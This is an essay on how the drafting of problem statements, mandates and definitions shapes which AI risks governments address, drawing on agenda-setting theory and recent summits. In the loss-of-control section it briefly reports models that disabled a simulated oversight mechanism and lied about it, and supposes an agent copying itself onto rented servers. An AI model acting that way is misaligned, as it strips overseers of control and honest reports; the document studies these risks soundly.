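# How the Drafting of Problem Statements Narrows Which AI Risks Governments Consider

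## Problem statements and the AI risks they sort

In AI policy, a problem statement is an official text that sets out what a summit, law, consultation or expert body is supposed to deal with. The statements for two recent summits differed on whether to include loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer reliably correct or stop. British officials preparing the first global AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, made loss of control one of two priorities in their short introduction, the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023). A year later, French officials described their own summit, due in Paris in February 2025, in a note to other EU governments, the Council of the European Union's *AI Action Summit* (2024). Their list of risks included misinformation, discrimination, malicious use, lack of transparency and a widening digital divide, but they did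 not mention loss of control.

Some narrowing of the set of risks that a process considers is unavoidable. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes a list of 24 kinds of AI risk that MIT researchers used to score more than 1,000 laws, standards and other documents. If a two-day summit divided sixteen working hours equally among the 24, each would get forty minutes. The British officials planned for about 100 participants, and they argued that a summit on everything would duplicate work that the OECD, the Council of Europe and others were already doing on other harms.

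Scientists make the same kind of choice. After Bletchley, governments commissioned a regular assessment of advanced AI's capabilities and risks. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capability, where the evidence is most limited and a careful reading of it is most useful. The report disclosed the cut in a footnote and pointed to a new UN scientific panel as one place for the broader concerns. The argument for narrowing the scope is good, but it depends on someone else actually covering the omitted risks.

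### The texts and who writes them

The British introduction is a scope note, which a host government's officials write weeks or months before a meeting. The UK government published this one on 25 September 2023, for a summit on 1 and 2 November. A theme list does a similar job with less explanation. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Council, which is the Swiss cabinet, set them in August 2026, ten months before the summit date given in the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*. These themes are so broad that they rule out almost nothing and commit the organisers to very little. Most of the sorting will happen when the organisers fill in the programme.

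A mandate sets out a body's task and can last for years. The governments or ministry that create the body usually write it. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI governance, both limited to non-military matters. It left the main topics of each Dialogue to two co-chairs appointed by the Assembly's president. States can therefore negotiate a mandate line by line and still leave part of the framing to be decided later by a much smaller group.

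Legislators, regulators or the experts they recruit write definitions while a law or code is still in draft, and these definitions determine what the rules will cover. Public consultations use lists of questions, which staff at a ministry or regulator usually write after choosing the subject but before choosing the rule. Respondents can raise other issues, but the officials who process the replies will be looking for answers to their own questions.

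The draft declaration or resolution comes last. The host or chair circulates it and other governments edit it, but by the end there is very little room to add anything. On 17 July 2025, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the Costa Rican and Spanish ambassadors who led the UN talks on the panel, sent every delegation a fourth revision under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless someone objects before a deadline, in this case one o'clock the next afternoon. A government that noticed a missing risk on the morning of the deadline would have had to hold up the whole agreement to add it.

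### Misuse, loss of control, concentration of power and societal harms

Misuse is harm caused by people who deliberately use AI for attacks, weapons, fraud or similar ends. Cyberattacks are the clearest example. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI (models that can do a wide range of tasks) in their operations, and that an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Governments treat this as a familiar security problem with a new tool. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* summarises an assessment, based partly on intelligence sources, which forecast that generative AI would strengthen attackers and make their attacks more effective. Biological weapons are a more serious danger. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to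 new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build one.

Loss of control is harm from AI systems that act against the intentions of their developers or users and that nobody can reliably correct or stop. The evidence so far comes largely from laboratories. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers told models to pursue a goal "at all costs", and some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. A catastrophe would require the combination of a system able to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the access to do so. Some experts find the severe scenarios implausible, and others think human extinction possible. Governments take the risk seriously mainly because the worst versions cannot be undone, so preparation has to start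 before there is proof.

Official definitions of loss of control differ. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), it covers "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio and colleagues use a stricter definition, under which regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators".

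Suppose an AI agent copies itself onto rented servers and engineers need two weeks to find and delete every copy. The EU code's wording and the bill's both cover this. The scientific report's probably does not, since the engineers regained control fairly easily. The bill, read literally, would also cover a chatbot that ignores an instruction. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, compared these and other definitions and found no common one. They warn of both false alarms over minor failures and early warning signs that nobody recognises. They propose grading incidents by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop, from "deviation" up to the end of humanity.

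Concentration of power is the gathering of economic, political or military power in a few hands through control of AI. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few companies or states can afford. If a country's hospitals, banks and ministries all come to depend on models from three foreign firms, those firms can set the terms and cut customers off. Competition authorities worry about the prices, and poorer countries worry about the dependence. Political power could also become more concentrated, because a leader whose AI systems could do the work of soldiers and civil servants would need the consent of far fewer people.

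Societal harms are effects such as discrimination, misinformation and job loss that spread through ordinary use, without an attacker or a runaway system. The evidence on job loss is mixed. Research from the United States and Denmark found no link between an occupation's exposure to AI and its overall employment. Several other studies that Bengio and colleagues review found that since late 2022 employment had fallen among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, while it held steady or grew for their older colleagues. Governments care about these harms because they affect very large numbers of people, and because labour, equality and media law already give governments responsibility for them.

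These groups overlap more than their definitions suggest. A person could instruct an AI system to escape control, which would be both misuse and loss of control. Disinformation is classified even less consistently. The British officials counted misinformation among the wider societal risks and referred it to other forums. Bengio and colleagues put "influence and manipulation" under malicious use, next to cyberattacks. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) for the China-based World Internet Conference, gave "information integrity" its own heading. The same foreign propaganda campaign that relies on AI could therefore be a priority under one scheme and left to other forums under another.

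### Named, deferred, optional, omitted

Once drafters have settled on their categories, a risk can meet one of four fates in the text. They can name it for action, defer it to another forum, list it as optional, or omit it. An invented scope note of three sentences is enough to show all four:

> Ministers will agree on joint tests for AI models that could help someone build a biological weapon. The effects of AI on jobs are a matter for the International Labour Organization. Delegations that wish to may also raise the issue of AI systems that resist shutdown.

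Misuse is named here. Somebody now has to write a paper on tests, and ministers will look foolish if they go home without an agreement. Job loss, a societal harm, is deferred, and its prospects depend on what the labour organization does with it. Loss of control is optional: any delegation may bring it up, and none has to. Concentration of power is omitted, and a reader who did not arrive with that risk in mind would probably never notice. (Political scientists who study agenda-setting have argued about omissions of this kind for decades.)

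The fates describe what a process is asked to do about a risk, whereas the MIT researchers scored each document from 1 to 3 for how extensively it covers each risk. Good coverage takes clear, specific references and several sentences of description. A long paragraph explaining why job loss belongs elsewhere could therefore score well and still give the process nothing to do about jobs. People can also discuss a risk that a text has deferred. The scope note assigned AI's wider societal impact to other bodies, but the chair's statement that the UK government issued from Bletchley records a "substantive discussion" of it.

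Real texts are also harder to sort than the invented one. The UN mandate mentions military AI only to exclude it, and it is unclear whether that counts as deferral. A separate UN General Assembly resolution, *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, covers military AI and excludes the civilian domain, so the two texts appear to divide the subject between them. But the panel's mandate doesn't refer to that resolution, so someone who read only the mandate would not learn where military AI is addressed. The boundary itself is also a problem. In June 2025, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) objected that a non-military limit could shut out many dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military applications. Qiao and colleagues set the same limit in their report. They called military uses an important part of AI safety governance but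 excluded them without suggesting who should address them.

### Drafting histories

A drafting history consists of the successive versions of a text and the comments on them. It lets a reader date a change and sometimes work out who wanted it. Official registers are the best source. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue*, for example, lists by date the consultations, drafts and readings behind the panel's mandate. Codes and regulations often go through published consultation rounds, with a new draft after each. Delegations usually exchange drafts of summit declarations in private, so outsiders depend on leaks. Whoever leaks a draft has a reason for choosing it, and it may be one of several in circulation.

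Successive UN drafts show how a military exclusion entered the plans for the Scientific Panel on AI and the Dialogue. The first published outline, the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), contained no such exclusion in February 2025. By early June, the opening paragraph of the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) included the words "non-military domain", but they described the 2024 Global Digital Compact, the earlier agreement from which the panel and the Dialogue derive. The third revision explicitly applied the limit to the new resolution itself, a change that Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* dates to 24 June. The fourth revision, circulated in July, extended the limit to everything the panel and the Dialogue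 would do.

The dates are clear, but who was responsible is not. In a covering letter that the United Nations (2025) published with the second revision, the chairs of the talks explained that they had worked from member states' edits and from "bridging proposals" where states diverged, but they named no state. It is also possible that no one won a concession in 2025. If the Compact was already confined to civilian matters, as the second revision stated, the later drafters may have just spelled out a limit they inherited, and the February outline would have omitted it only because its writers took it for granted.

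In the same record, the February outline had the panel scanning the horizon and offering "early warnings" about rapidly evolving AI technologies, but in the final mandate its assessments consist of "synthesizing and analysing existing research". This change looks more like a real loss, and it matters most for risks on which research lags behind the technology, such as loss of control. The comparison still needs some caution, because the outline came with a warning that its points were not necessarily proposals for the wording of the resolution.

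A single text supports much weaker conclusions. The French note is a three-page information item for a meeting of transport, telecoms and energy ministers. Its drafters wrote that the Paris summit would build on Bletchley. They may have thought loss of control was already being dealt with, run short of space, or wanted it off the agenda; the note is consistent with all three. The 2026 scientific report has a similar unexplained gap. In one of its forewords, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that it reviews AI's impacts on "labour markets, human autonomy and concentration of power", but the table of contents has a section on each of the first two and none on the third. The writers may have cut a chapter or spread the subject across others, or the minister's staff may have worked from an old outline. We would need an earlier draft to find out.

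## What agenda-setting theory predicts

A risk's absence from one French note could have several explanations. A pattern across many texts is easier to interpret, because political scientists have worked out since the 1960s what to expect if something other than a problem's seriousness decides whether governments discuss it. They study agenda-setting, the process by which some issues come up for official decision and others do not. The founders of the field mostly studied American towns and federal agencies, not AI, but each of their theories implies a falsifiable prediction about AI texts. These theories all have to be weighed against the more mundane explanation that drafters include the risks with the best evidence and leave out those that somebody else is handling.

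### Keeping issues off the agenda

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) that a society always has more possible conflicts than its politics can handle, so people must fight over which conflict to have before they fight over who wins it. According to the handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider*, this "conflict of conflicts" was the book's major contribution. Schattschneider called the mechanism the mobilisation of bias. Every organisation has members, procedures and habits that suit some disputes and suppress others, even if nobody intends this. A finance ministry, for example, has a form for estimating costs but probably has none for human extinction.

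If this is right, the organisation that drafts an AI text, and the outside groups it hears from, should predict the list of risks better than the evidence does. Lemke, Trein and Varone (2024), in *Defining artificial intelligence as a policy problem*, summarise research finding that consultations organised by the executive branch tend to favour companies and business groups, which have the money and staff to supply expertise when officials need it. Drafters should then name risks whose remedies would cost those companies money less often than risks that officials can blame on criminals. For example, they should name concentration of power less often than misuse. The prediction fails if drafters who listen mainly to companies name both equally often.

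Some early evidence suggests that concentration of power can receive attention in AI policy debates. In *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology*, Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues (2021) read 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018 and found a recurring complaint that a few large companies dominated the field and neglected society's needs. But the sample mixed government documents with those from think tanks, consultancies and civil society groups, which a fair test of Schattschneider's argument would have to separate.

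In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz turned the mobilisation of bias into a claim about power. They criticised Robert Dahl's study of New Haven, Connecticut, which looked at who got their way in actual decisions. Dahl observed that a citizens' commission there had never vetoed the mayor's proposals, and took this as a sign that it had almost no power. Bachrach and Baratz answered that the commission might equally have been so powerful that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike, which would have produced the same record of decisions.

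In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) write that a non-decision occurs when a community's values, rules and power relations "effectively prevent certain grievances from developing into full-fledged issues". It differs from a decision not to act because nobody raises the question. Their example comes from a study of a small town given the pseudonym Springdale. School administrators there had serious grievances but kept them to themselves, because the town traditionally settled everything by unanimous vote, rural values prevailed, and few of its leaders were professionals.

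A summit declaration that needs everyone's agreement puts diplomats in much the same position. A delegation that worries about loss of control, but expects one large state to object, may leave the subject out of its comments. Bachrach and Baratz's theory therefore predicts that governments will submit fewer amendments on disputed risks where every state has a veto than the same governments submit in forums that vote by majority. If they submit just as many and the amendments are openly rejected, the theory is wrong about this case, and the risks were left out because the amendments were defeated.

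### Getting issues onto the agenda

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of American health and transport policy, describes three "streams" that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong, often because of a bad statistic or a disaster. In the policy stream, specialists refine their favourite proposals for years, sometimes long before a problem arises that they could solve. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of administration and the public mood. An issue can advance when an advocate, whom Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, joins all three streams during a short "window".

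In Kingdon's theory, a risk needs more than a frightening research finding to get into an AI text. Officials must also have a workable remedy to attach to it, and a recent incident or a new government must have made ministers receptive. Suppose the evidence for two risks is equally worrying, but officials can order a laboratory test for one next month and have only a treaty proposal for the other. The theory implies that drafters will include the testable risk over the other. It is wrong if they name risks without ready remedies just as often as risks with them.

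The test means little unless someone specifies the window before looking at the text. An analyst who finds a new risk in a text can nearly always find an election or a scandal in the previous six months.

Deborah Stone argued in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (*Political Science Quarterly*, 1989) that a hardship becomes a political problem when people can tell a story in which human action caused it. Stone described four kinds of story. In an intentional story, somebody knowingly did the harm. In an inadvertent one, somebody acted on purpose but did not foresee or want the result. In a mechanical one, a device or an organisation carries out a human plan without any will of its own. In an accidental one, nobody is to blame. The textbook chapter *Developing Causal Stories* gives hurricanes as an example of an accidental cause, and companies that chose profits over controlling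 pollution as an intentional one.

Suppose a chatbot helps a user make a poison. Officials could describe this as a poisoner's crime, a company's careless release, a machine doing what its designers built it to do, or bad luck. The police would deal with a crime, whereas carelessness would call for duties on the developer. Stone's theory thus predicts that a text's later paragraphs will place obligations on the people its opening paragraphs blame. A law that blames terrorists in its preamble and then puts nearly all its duties on developers would count against the theory.

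Loss of control fits Stone's scheme badly because the scheme accounts only for human purposes. In a loss-of-control scenario, engineers build a system they do not understand, and it then acts against their wishes. If Stone is right, drafters will tend to describe this as negligence by a developer or misuse by a user, and will find it hard to classify when neither description fits.

*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three AI manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, accuses AI laboratories of not taking the problem seriously and calls for international limits or a halt. The investor Marc Andreessen blames pessimism and regulation, and wants faster development. The Distributed AI Research Institute blames existing inequalities, and wants affected communities to be able to refuse harmful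 systems. Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that such stories narrow the choices governments consider. The proposed remedies do differ with the diagnoses, but the paper analyses only one manifesto from each camp and no government texts, so the effect on governments remains a conjecture.

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones examined why policy stays the same for years and then changes suddenly. They argued that policy stays stable while its "venue" (the institution in charge) and its "policy image" (how people commonly think of the subject) support each other. While Americans associated nuclear power with progress and cheap electricity, one federal commission and one congressional committee largely controlled it. Once people associated it with accidents and waste, courts, state governments and other committees got involved, each giving critics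 another place to be heard.

For AI texts, this implies that the list of risks should change abruptly when the subject moves to a different host, ministry or organisation, and change little otherwise. It would count against the theory if a new host kept the old list, or if the list changed gradually under the same host.

AI also has an unusual number of possible venues. Lemke and colleagues point out that a few policy fields, such as energy and environment, could deal with nuclear power, whereas AI affects health, defence, criminal justice, labour and transport, among others. They use the term "problem definition uncertainty" for the early period when old definitions no longer fit and new ones are still vague. Ministries can use this uncertainty to promote their own issues. For example, a labour ministry and an interior ministry might both describe AI accurately but agree on very little.

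Shockley has asked whether Baumgartner and Jones's theory identifies the causes of change or only describes its pattern. The question matters here because an election could cause both a change of venue and a new list of risks, without the change of venue causing the new list.

### The power to write the proposal

These theories predict the direction of the pressure but not how far a drafter can shift the outcome. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) model this in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. Their example is a school superintendent who proposes a budget to residents, who can vote yes or no but cannot propose a figure of their own. If they vote no, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. Romer and Rosenthal call the official who makes the proposal the agenda setter.

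The same model works for AI rules. Put the strictness of safety testing on a scale from 0 to 10, with the status quo at 2. The median voter, who has half the others on each side, would like 5. Assume that everyone prefers whichever option is closer to their own ideal, and votes yes in a tie. The median voter is 3 points from the status quo and so accepts any proposal *p* that is no further away than that:

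|*p* − 5| ≤ |2 − 5| = 3

Any proposal from 2 to 8 therefore passes. Voters who want more than 5 also prefer 8 to 2, so together with the median voter they form a majority. A drafter who wants 9 proposes 8, one who wants 3 proposes 3, and both proposals pass. In both cases the median voter would have preferred 5 but never had the chance to vote for it.

The drafter's power depends heavily on what happens if the proposal is rejected. If rejection leaves the status quo at 4 and the median voter prefers 5, the median voter will reject anything above 6, so a drafter who wants 9 has to settle for 6. The worse the outcome without an agreement, the more an ambitious drafter can get the others to accept.

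Romer and Rosenthal derived a prediction from this that could easily have proved false. In Oregon, school districts could levy a certain amount without asking voters, equal to each district's 1916 base plus 6% a year. Districts with a small base in 1916 therefore had a worse fallback six decades later. The model implies that, other things being equal, these districts should have had larger school budgets. If voters simply got what the median voter wanted, the 1916 base would make no difference.

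International texts often need everyone's consent. If three states with ideals of 3, 5 and 9 must decide unanimously rather than by majority vote, only proposals from 2 to 4 can pass. The state that wants 5 would accept up to 8, and the state that wants 9 would accept anything up to the top of the scale, but the state that wants 3 is only 1 point from the status quo of 2 and rejects anything above 4.

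| Voting rule | Status quo | Proposals that pass | Result if the drafter wants 9 | Result if the drafter wants 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2 | 2 to 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Majority | 4 | 4 to 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Unanimity | 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Unanimity | 4 | 4 only | 4 | 4 |

With the status quo at 2, the ambitious drafter gets only half of what a majority would have allowed if the vote must be unanimous, while the cautious drafter loses nothing. Consensus texts should therefore end up close to the position of the least willing government, however ambitious their hosts are.

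A second issue, limits on concentration of power, has a status quo of 1, and the three states would like 6, 7 and 8. The drafter circulates a text that sets testing at 4 and doesn't mention concentration of power. If the states accept the text, testing goes to 4. If they reject it, testing stays at 2. Concentration of power stays at 1 either way, so their votes cannot affect it.

All three states want much stricter limits on concentrated power. If they could add a clause, even a limit of 10 would pass unanimously, because the state that wants 6 is closer to 10 (4 points away) than to the status quo (5 points away). But they can't add one, and the draft has no such clause for them to vote on. A drafter who opposes these limits can prevent them by leaving the subject out, and a drafter who has never thought about the subject has the same effect. On testing, however, the drafter still has to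 satisfy the most reluctant state. Omitting a subject can therefore give a drafter more influence than making a strong opening proposal, and it produces no dissenting votes.

The UN's silence procedure, which lets delegations only accept or block a text, comes close to these conditions. Most non-binding texts fit them less closely. Romer and Rosenthal assume a single vote, complete knowledge of what voters want, and a fallback that the drafter cannot change. They also leave out coalitions and vote-trading. Their *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979) extends the analysis to uncertain turnout and a sequence of elections, but a summit declaration differs from a school budget in more basic ways.

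Governments can sign a non-binding declaration without following it. A government that wants a strictness of 3 can sign a declaration at 8 and keep its policy at 2, because no court will enforce the text. A government that wants 9 can adopt 9 at home whatever the declaration says. Non-binding texts may therefore be stricter than the model implies and matter less. Drafters can also choose words that one state interprets as 3 and another as 8, which they could not do with a school budget.

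The fallback is also unclear, because no law determines what happens if talks on a declaration collapse. The host may publish a chair's summary, or the willing states may sign without the others, in which case the reluctant state had no real veto. Failure may embarrass the host more than anyone else, which would give the guests some of the power that only the drafter has in the model. Delegations also accept one paragraph in exchange for another, and they meet again the following year, when someone else writes the draft.

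Governments can still take up an omitted issue elsewhere. The model's claim about omitted issues is therefore strongest for a law or mandate that determines what an institution may do. Leaving an issue out of a declaration mainly affects what the meeting itself works on.

### Working backwards from the remedy

Carol Bacchi, an Australian political scientist, starts with a proposed solution and asks what problem it implies. If a government responds to the small number of women in senior jobs by offering women training, it implies that the problem is their lack of training. Employers' behaviour then goes unexamined without anyone having to argue that it is irrelevant. *Analysing Policy* (2009) turns this approach into a set of questions: what problem the proposal implies, what it takes for granted, how that view came about, what it leaves unexamined, what effects it has, and how people spread,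 defend or challenge it. In an earlier passage that Ulnicane and colleagues quote, Bacchi warned that frames "affect what can be thought about".

A ministry that proposes labels for AI-generated video similarly implies that the problem is viewers who cannot tell what is real. Its proposal does nothing about how few companies own the video generators. Bacchi offers a way of reading texts rather than a hypothesis, but her approach suggests that when a text lists many risks in its introduction and proposes remedies for only a few, later work should follow the remedies. If officials later work just as hard on the risks for which the text proposed nothing, the remedies were a poor guide to what the government thought the problem was.

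Mark and Morison's *Governing AI Decision‐Making* (2025) applied Bacchi's approach to the United States, the European Union and China. They examined policy documents, proposals and government statements, mostly from 2020 to early 2025, to see how each government treated algorithms that make or inform public decisions, such as those made by courts and welfare offices. They used Bacchi's questions to guide the comparison but did not work through them one by one.

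Mark and Morison found an "innovation gap" in the United States. The typical remedy is to remove obstacles, which implies that the obstacles are the problem. President Trump's 2025 order on AI revoked policies his administration considered barriers to innovation, and the budget office then removed every reference to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a Biden-era statement of principles, from its guidance to federal agencies. The Biden administration had cared more about safeguards, but it too relied largely on voluntary commitments. Mark and Morison find that American policy lacks new legal protections, such as a clear right to an explanation of an algorithm's decision.

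The EU defined the problem as a "trust deficit". Its AI Act treats regulation as a way to make people willing to use AI, and it puts many public-sector systems, including those that decide on welfare, in a high-risk category with extra duties. People affected by a high-risk system's decision also have a right to an explanation. This approach assumes that explaining a decision makes the decision-maker accountable, but someone who loses a benefit may receive an excellent explanation and still have no power to change anything.

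In their reading, Chinese policy is about a "stability risk". Officials worry that algorithms could spread false information or unsettle public opinion, and their rules require generative AI output to conform to "core socialist values". China's 2021 privacy law gives people rights against automated decisions but has broad exemptions for state agencies. The regulations mainly cover private platforms and barely address the state's own use of algorithms in surveillance and policing.

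The issues left out in the European and Chinese cases are both close to concentration of power. None of the three labels has much to do with loss of control, but a study of court and welfare algorithms would be unlikely to cover that risk, so its absence is only weak evidence that these governments ignored it.

The method is also partly circular, because Mark and Morison identify each government's view of the problem largely from its policies and then use that view to explain those policies. To avoid this, a researcher would have to identify the view from early documents and use it to predict later rules.

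Their own findings include something close to such a test, and the result does not fit the theory well. Governments that define the problem so differently should adopt different policies, but Mark and Morison found that all three had recently moved towards lighter regulation. China's final 2023 rules on generative AI were noticeably milder than the draft, after companies objected. In February 2025 the EU withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability, days after announcing a €200 billion investment plan. Competition and the hope of economic growth seem to have pushed all three governments in the same direction, however each had defined the problem. The framing may still have affected which rules each government had available to soften.

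### Whether anyone can prove an exclusion

Theories of hidden exclusion are very hard to refute, which is the main objection to them. If a government discusses a risk, the theorist can call the discussion superficial, and if it does not, the theorist can call the silence a non-decision. A two-page declaration also leaves out countless things, so an analyst who already believes that companies control AI policy will notice that it omits market power and overlook other omissions, such as solar storms.

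Dahl had insisted that a claim about a ruling elite be tested against concrete decisions. Geoffrey Debnam renewed the criticism in *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), arguing that Bachrach and Baratz's approach did not help empirical research and confused covert control with a general mobilisation of bias. Debnam's distinction is useful for AI texts. Researchers can look for an order if a minister's adviser told officials to delete a paragraph, but there may be no order and no culprit if officials left out a risk because their department had never dealt with it.

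Bachrach and Baratz had anticipated part of the objection. They accepted that nobody can observe a non-decision, since by definition it is an event that did not happen. But they argued that a researcher can observe the suppressed grievance and the rules and values that suppress it. In Springdale, the administrators' complaints existed whether or not they reached a town vote.

Drafting histories make this reply much stronger. If a risk disappears between drafts, as the "early warnings" did from the plans for the UN panel, the drafters at least knew about it. A rejected amendment is stronger evidence, because it shows that somebody raised the issue and others had the chance to include it.

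Drafts cannot reveal self-censorship by people who drop a concern before writing anything, as the Springdale administrators did. The best available check is to compare what the same government writes in different documents. If its national strategy discusses loss of control at length but its comments on a summit draft omit the subject, the government clearly had the concern, and the summit's rules become a plausible reason for the omission. Researchers should also fix the list of risks in advance, so that they don't search a text afterwards for a convenient omission. The critics are right that this method cannot detect a risk that no official has written down anywhere.

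## How defining the technology decides which risks are in scope

Drafters can exclude a risk without mentioning it, or even intending to, by defining the technology so that the systems that cause it fall outside the text. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier research on Seattle, where city employees did not regard either automated licence plate readers or software that matches faces to police booking photos as AI. If the city had passed a rule on AI, those employees would probably not have applied it to either product. Wrongful stops caused by misread plates could then have escaped the rule without anyone deciding that they were unimportant.

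The definition of the technology limits the risks a problem statement can list to harms that at least one covered system can cause. Some of these harms are only partly covered, because systems outside the definition can cause them too. For example, scammers use both old and new chatbots, so a text about the newest models can list fraud, but its remedies will miss anyone who commits fraud with an older one.

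The table applies four definitions from real policy documents to four invented systems.

| System and typical harm | Frontier AI | General-purpose AI | High-risk uses in the EU's 2021 proposal | Non-military AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest general-purpose model, which may resist correction | Covered | Covered | Only in a listed use | Covered, unless an army uses it |
| Three-year-old chatbot that writes scam messages | Not covered | Covered | Only in a listed use | Covered |
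| Software that ranks job applicants and discriminates | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Software that picks targets for an army and hits civilians | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The software that ranks applicants drops out of the first two columns, although neither definition mentions discrimination.

In 2019 Krafft and colleagues examined whether researchers and policymakers meant the same thing by AI. They surveyed 98 AI researchers with one questionnaire and 86 with another, and read 40 policy documents from governments, companies and other organisations. They sorted the definitions using a scheme from a standard textbook, which separates definitions that compare machines to humans from those based on how well a machine reasons or achieves its goals. About two-thirds of the researchers in the second survey preferred definitions based on reasoning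 or goals, while 57% of the definitions in the policy documents compared machines to humans. Fifteen of the 40 documents made recommendations about AI without defining it.

Krafft and colleagues worried that definitions based on human likeness would draw regulators towards hypothetical machines and away from existing technology such as licence plate readers. In their first survey, 83% of researchers agreed that oppression and discrimination were relevant to AI, but only 42% said the same of threats to humanity's existence. They did not test whether a document's definition of AI affected which risks it discussed. The study is also dated, because general-purpose models now do much of what seemed hypothetical in 2019. Recent drafters more often define their subject by how capable the AI is, what it is for, or who uses it.

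### Frontier AI

The British officials who prepared the Bletchley summit defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The generality requirement excludes software built for one job, and with it the harms that come mostly from such software, such as unfair refusals of loans or benefits. The capability requirement excludes general models that are less capable than the most advanced ones, even though a fraudster doesn't need the best model and a company that cuts corners will often run a cheap old one.

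The UK government included narrow systems with dangerous capabilities in its scope because officials could not know how general the riskiest future systems would be. A specialised tool for designing toxins would therefore qualify, but software that ranks job applicants would not, because its harm comes from being used in hiring rather than from any unusual ability.

This definition covers nearly all loss-of-control risks, since the most capable systems are the most likely to escape correction. It also covers some misuse risks. It could even include concentration of power, because so few companies can build frontier models, so something other than the definition must explain why the officials did not make that risk a priority.

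Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* traces the term "frontier" to an OpenAI white paper of July 2023. Later that month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and defined frontier models as those that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Taken literally, this definition excluded every model then on sale. Critics saw the concept as a way to postpone regulation and protect current products. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, called it "an undefinable moving-target term" that excluded existing models from governance.

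By writing "match or exceed", the British officials let the best existing models back in, which answers part of Strait's complaint. The moving target remains. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise a finding by the UN's scientific panel that the capacity of AI agents for software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months. At those rates the best model's capacity grows in a year by a factor of between

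2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

A year from now, today's leading model would thus have between about an eighth and a third of the best model's capacity. It would have stopped counting as frontier AI long before then, but it would still have every ability it had when it qualified. If it could help a novice make a weapon, that danger would remain.

The alternative, a fixed threshold, has the opposite fault. If officials had set one at the level of the best model of 2023, it would now cover many ordinary products. A relative term shifts as models improve, which keeps attention on models that nobody has had time to test. The British officials argued that even developers sometimes cannot predict what their next model will do, and that hostile people might get access to it by default. They also said that the government was working to identify where the frontier lay, which suggests that the definition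 was not enough to locate it.

This definition is sensible for a two-day meeting about what may come next, but it would work poorly in a law because a company's duties would lapse whenever a competitor released something better.

### General-purpose AI in the scientific report

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues cover general-purpose AI and focus on the most advanced systems. The choice of what to cover has different effects from the choice of what to focus on.

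The technology a report covers shapes how it groups risks. A report on credit-scoring software could group them by the people affected, from borrowers to bank regulators. A general-purpose model is not built for one task, so Bengio and colleagues group risks by whether they come from a person misusing the model, the model malfunctioning, or the combined effects of widespread use, which they call systemic risks. Eight risks have their own sections, and four of these are under malicious use, which is about what one would expect for a tool that anyone can turn to a new purpose. Job losses also belong on the list because a model that can do many tasks can affect many occupations. None of the eight sections is about policing, lending or welfare.

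The focus on the frontier explains the cuts to the second edition better than the choice of general-purpose models as the subject, since those models still caused bias and privacy problems in 2026. The cut is harder to justify for environmental impacts than for bias, because the largest models presumably take the most electricity to train.

The UN panel is a rough comparison for the safety report because Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa. The General Assembly asked the panel to study all non-military AI. Tanner and colleagues describe its first report as covering seven domains, including the environment, human rights, democracy, culture and child safety. The panel also reported how concentrated computing power is, with the United States holding about 75% of the total in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%.

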